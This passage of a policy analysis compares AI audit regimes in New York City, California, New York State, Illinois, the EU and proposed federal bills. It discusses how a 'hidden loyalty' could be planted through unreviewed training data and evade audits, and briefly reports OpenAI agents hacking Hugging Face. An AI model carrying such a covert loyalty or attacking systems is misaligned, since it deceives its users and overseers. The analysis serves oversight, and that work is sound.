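In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law in its first two years. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, as *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports. Some of the 17 may not be violations, but the city's checks were evidently not thorough.

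The city had also waited for complaints, and it received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to its helpline, operators sent only three to the right place. Applicants also often don't know that a tool has screened them, so they have no reason to call, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including doing more checks on its own initiative.

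### What the hiring auditors could see

Even an employer that obeys the law may get an audit that reveals little. The city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, but in practice the auditor depends on whatever data the employer or vendor provides. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the reliability of that data among the law's main problems. They work for a firm that sells audits, so they have direct experience of these problems and a commercial interest in auditing.

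The city also lets a vendor pool data from many employers for one audit. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* warns that this blurs differences between jobs. Suppose a tool selects 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women for engineering jobs, and the reverse for nursing jobs. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.6 for each job. If 100 men and 100 women applied for each, the pooled selection rate would be 40 percent for both sexes, a ratio of 1.

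The audit doesn't cover how the vendor trained the tool. A vendor could secretly train it to favor graduates of one university, and the tool would pass as long as the sexes and the racial groups did equally well.

### California and New York drop the audit

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These thresholds avoid the worst fault of the hiring law, whose coverage depends on how much weight a company's recruiters give a score. A company can dispute that weight much more easily than its revenue.

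Both states considered annual outside audits and then dropped them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required them starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the report must disclose the involvement of third-party evaluators, "if any". A developer that used no third-party evaluators could therefore meet this requirement by saying so.

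The original RAISE Act would have made large developers hire an auditor every year and publish a redacted report. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law dropped the audit requirement and a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that it creates an office with rule-making power in the state's Department of Financial Services. A specialized office could do better than the city's consumer agency, but without an audit report it will have mostly the developers' own documents to read. In May 2026 a state senator introduced a bill that would add outside verification to the law.

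### Illinois requires one

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds as California. A large developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on risk frameworks and public reports. This duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

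Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as employers do in New York City. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. This is a clear improvement on New York City's hiring law, whose rules leave the auditor and the company to agree on access.

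The auditor's report must explain any material departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls, and state which information the auditor reviewed. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can request access to the report, but the developer may still remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. It must describe and justify what it removes, as far as it can without revealing the secret. Brundage and colleagues proposed an arbitrator for disputes about redactions, but Illinois does not have one.

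Illinois can fine a company that skips the audit up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). For the smallest developer covered, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and a thorough audit could cost more than the fine. But a missing audit will be much easier to notice than in New York City, because there are only a few large developers and all of them must register with the state from 2027.

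NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must address and lets the developer decide how strict to be about each. A company could follow a lax framework perfectly and get a clean report.

Training data is not on the list. The closest subject is how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification" by people inside or outside the company. Because changing the training data changes the weights, an auditor could reasonably ask who can change the data, and might then learn that nobody had reviewed the 400 conversations Halden's engineer added. But a developer could just as reasonably limit that part of its framework to hackers and stolen files, and the auditor would then check only that.

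The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes most hidden loyalties. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Overpriced transformers wouldn't meet that threshold. A loyalty planted to help a chief executive seize power might do enough harm, but that harm counts only if the model helps make certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A model that obeys the chief executive isn't evading its developer's control, so the framework could omit this loyalty unless the company expected it to cause harm in one of the other ways.

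### California certifies auditors that nobody has to hire

In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register with the state from 2029. SB 813 creates a higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organizations. The state decides who may use that title, and applicants must show that they can assess AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one, according to the bill text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and those that want an audit choose their own auditor.

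Developers still have one incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit carried out under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, suggests that a court might count the audit in the company's favor. This gives companies a reason to want a clean report, and therefore to look for a lenient auditor.

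The state can suspend or remove an organization for conflicts of interest or misleading reports. Registered auditors may not check their own earlier work, or assign people to audit something they were responsible for at the company in the past 12 months. The legislature weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

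The auditor gives its report to the company. The certified organizations also report to the state and the legislature every year, but those reports cover their methods and funding, not their findings. Neither law requires auditors to examine training data or look for hidden loyalties.

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed this up, so the state should publish its certification criteria by May 2027. The order also asked for recommendations, due by 16 November 2026, on whether to place verifiers inside AI companies and have them check the safety reports that SB 53 requires. Virginia is studying a similar system, according to DLA Piper (2026).

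### The European code

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls for outside evaluation of models that pose "systemic risk". Under the AI Act, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose such a risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have to show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

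A company that signs agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. It can skip the outside tests if the model is as safe as one that has already been assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The company initially decides whether either exception applies. Similar discretion weakened the New York hiring law, but the company must explain its decision to the AI Office, while a New York employer that thinks it is exempt doesn't have to explain its decision to anyone.

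The AI Office receives the company's full report on each model, while the public gets at most a summary. The code's standards for evaluation teams mention access to relevant training data where the risk and the method call for it, which goes further than any of the American laws. But the risks that every signatory must assess are weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so an evaluator might never ask for the data that would reveal a commercial loyalty.

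| Rule | Is an outside audit required? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who sees the report? | Are training data or hidden loyalties covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New York City, Local Law 144** | Yes, if the employer's tool is covered | The employer or vendor | The public sees a summary | No |
| **California, SB 53** | No | The developer, if it wants one | The public sees a summary of any outside evaluation | No |
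| **New York, RAISE Act** | No, after amendment | The developer, if it wants one | The public sees a summary of any outside evaluation | No |
| **Illinois** | Yes, from 2028 | The developer | The public and the state see a redacted copy | Only if the developer's framework covers them |
| **California, SB 813 and AB 1405** | No | The developer, from registered auditors | The developer | No |
| **EU Code of Practice** | Outside tests, with exceptions, for companies that sign | The developer | The AI Office, and the public may see a summary | Data access where appropriate, hidden loyalties not named |

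### Employees who report what an audit misses

An employee may already know what an auditor would have to search for. SB 53 and the Illinois law both forbid developers to silence or punish employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations, and both require large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a late version of the Illinois bill, requires the company to update the employee every month and to show the reports to its officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director whom the employee accuses doesn't see that report. This matters if the chief executive ordered the loyalty, although the other directors may be slow to act against the person who runs the company.

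The special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It might not cover someone who prepares post-training conversations and noticed how often Halden came out ahead. Without it, that person would have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws. Those laws protect reports of illegal conduct, and a data worker may not know whether slanted purchasing advice is illegal.

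New York's legislature removed whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act before it passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the hiring case, too, the recruiters who use a hidden tool are better placed to report it than the applicants. California's AB 1405 protects employees of auditing firms, who might otherwise have to stay silent when a superior softens a report to keep a client.

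### Could Washington override the states?

President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI in December 2025, and in March 2026 the administration asked Congress to override state AI laws. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge a state law in court, but it can't repeal one. Congress had not passed an override by early December 2026, so the state laws remain in force.

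The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace some state rules and add its own audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by the commentator amuse, describes two levels of duty. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework, if followed, is good enough. The largest weakness of the Illinois audit is that it does not judge this, and that weakness matters most for companies of this size.

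The bill's critics disagree about who should do the checking. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants government reviewers and thinks outside audits alone aren't enough. amuse worries about a shortage of assessors, since a developer that can't get an appointment can't release its model. That worry is realistic, because Brundage and colleagues counted only a few hundred people doing such work full-time. The bill would have Congress's own auditors examine the market for assessors every year.

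Illinois has prepared for a federal law by letting its agency accept compliance with federal rules instead of the state's own, but only if the federal rules require outside audits that are at least roughly as strict. This wouldn't protect the audit requirement if Congress forbade states to regulate.

Anthropic also circulated a draft federal bill, which leaked in the autumn. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, defended the draft by arguing that any override of state law should be narrow and that states should keep their whistleblower laws. Zvi replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft's federal standard was too weak to justify any override.

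Democrats won large majorities in both houses in November, but the president opposes binding rules and can veto them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection for AI staff might win enough votes from both parties to override a veto. An audit requirement will probably be harder to pass.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for federal legislation that goes well beyond any current law. It would require risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models, and the government could block their training or release. Independent evaluators would also work inside the companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic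 CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

Such evaluators could notice changes that a yearly visit would miss, and they might hear doubts that staff share with one another but never put in a report. The tests in Amodei's outline are aimed at biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and other threats to national security, so the law would still have to tell evaluators to look for hidden loyalties. Employee-like access also has limits, since the engineer's own colleagues in the Halden case had it and saw nothing.

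David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, calls this kind of plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without anyone's permission, and that they wanted friendly evaluators to police their competitors. He described METR as "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that he made the same charge against the November outline. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) portrays most of the AI safety field as an extension of Anthropic.

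Outside assessors depend on developers. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the company Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the California State Senate's website. METR also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Lawyers could argue over whether free credits count as a "financial interest" under the Illinois law.

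But this charge is an argument for stricter rules on who picks and pays the evaluators. Letting developers check themselves would give them even more control than a friendly evaluator would. Amodei's outline partly answers the charge by having the government choose the testers. Whether that works depends on who writes the licensing criteria, and most people with the relevant experience have worked with or for the companies.

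Anthropic and OpenAI have also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration of 9 November 2026 backed by six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the declaration promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines. It does not specify who decides when testing is appropriate. If the developer decides, a company that never invites a tester will be as hard to fault as a New York employer that never publishes an audit.
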